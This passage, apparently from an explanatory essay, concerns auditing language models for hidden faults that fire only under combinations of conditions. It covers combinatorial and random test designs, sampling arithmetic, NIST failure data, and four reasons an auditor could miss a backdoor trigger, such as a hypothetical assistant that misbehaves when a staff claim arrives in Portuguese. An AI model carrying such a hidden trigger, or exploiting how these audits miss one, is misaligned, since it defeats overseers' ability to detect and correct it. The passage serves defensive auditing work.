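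The researchers call this an initial finding and don't report how often the score would detect a trigger or raise a false alarm. A single word triggers the planted fault, so the interactions are inside the network and not between separate conditions in the input. The score is high when the trigger is in the text, so it could help to monitor a model in use, but an auditor who has only harmless texts would still have to find the trigger.

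### Choosing tests that cover combinations

Suppose an assistant is tested under ten on-off conditions, such as whether the sender claims to be staff, and a fault appears whenever three particular conditions are all on. The fault appears in 128 of the 1,024 possible settings. An auditor who starts with everything off and turns on one condition at a time runs 11 tests and never sees the fault. Each condition has no effect on its own, so someone who adds the effects would predict no fault in the other 1,013 settings.

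Random settings do much better. If each condition is on half the time, a test has a one in eight chance of turning on all three. The chance that twenty tests all miss the fault is (7/8)^20, or about 7%.

A combinatorial test design improves on random testing by making sure that every small combination occurs. For pairs, each two conditions must appear in all four states (both on, both off, and each on without the other). Six tests are enough for ten conditions:

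1. In the first test, turn everything off.
2. For the other five tests, give each condition a different set of three tests in which it is on. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five.

Any two of these sets share at least one test, so every pair of conditions is on together at least once. Each set also includes a test that the other lacks, so each condition is also on without the other. Eight tests can cover all 190 pairs of twenty conditions in the same way. A similar design, originally for industrial experiments, covers every triple of up to 11 conditions in 12 tests.

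The table compares these methods, assuming that any three of the ten conditions are equally likely to be the ones that cause the fault.

| Method | Tests | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One condition at a time, starting with all off | 11 | 0% |
| Random settings | 6 | 55% |
| Design that covers every pair | 6 | 75% |
| Random settings | 20 | 93% |
| Design that covers every triple | 12 | 100% |

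Once a test fails, the auditor can turn its conditions off one by one to find the three that matter.

The figures for random settings depend on each condition being on half the time. If an auditor instead samples real messages, and each condition independently holds in 1% of them, all three occur together in one message in a million. A sample of twenty would almost certainly miss the fault, and the auditor would need about three million messages for a 95% chance of finding it. A designed test avoids this problem because the auditor sets the conditions.

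Language models also don't always respond the same way to the same prompt. If the fault appears only half the time when its conditions hold, the 12-test design may have as little as a 50% chance of finding it. Running each test five times, for a total of 60 runs, raises that minimum to about 97%.

How many conditions a design should cover depends on how many it takes to trigger real faults. In 2004, Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and colleagues published the share of known failures in conventional software that a given number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger.

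| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing single conditions would have missed between 32% and 71% of these failures, while testing every combination of three conditions would have missed at most 11%. The figures include only failures that someone had found and diagnosed, so they probably undercount those that need many conditions. They also come from programs with a fairly clear list of settings. A language model accepts any text, so an auditor has to decide which conditions to list, and no test design can cover a condition that the auditor leaves out.

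### Four reasons for missing a fault

Suppose an auditor of the customer-service assistant approves it without ever testing a staff claim in Portuguese. There are at least four possible reasons:

- **An additive reading.** The auditor considered the combination but expected it to be safe, because each condition was harmless alone.
- **An additive format.** The explanation gave a score for each condition and nothing for the pair, so even a careful reader couldn't tell that the pair was dangerous.
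- **Too few tests.** The auditor would have tried the combination eventually but ran out of time.
- **A trigger nobody thought of.** The auditor never considered that the language might matter.

The last two have the best support. *AuditBench* shows that running more tests, and more varied ones, helps, and the Jane Street contest shows how hard it is to guess an unexpected trigger. The apartment experiments are the nearest thing to evidence about format. Showing people the coefficients made them worse at correcting a mistake that depended on a combination of conditions, but information overload could explain that result.

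None of these studies separates additive reasoning from other reasons an auditor might miss a combination. The user studies found that people sum signed bars when they can see them, but didn't observe those people auditing a model. The auditing exercises record what auditors found, but not what they expected from combinations they hadn't tried. If an auditor didn't test a combination, the record doesn't show whether they wrongly ruled it out or never thought of it.

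Any one of the four reasons can also mask the effect of the others. If an auditor has never thought of the language, a better explanation of a harmless English message won't help, and neither will learning not to treat causes as additive. A study that changed only the explanation format, and used a trigger as obscure as the Game of Life, might find no benefit even if additive formats do cause auditors to miss faults with more ordinary triggers. To measure the effect of the format, researchers would have to give auditors the list of conditions and enough time to test them.
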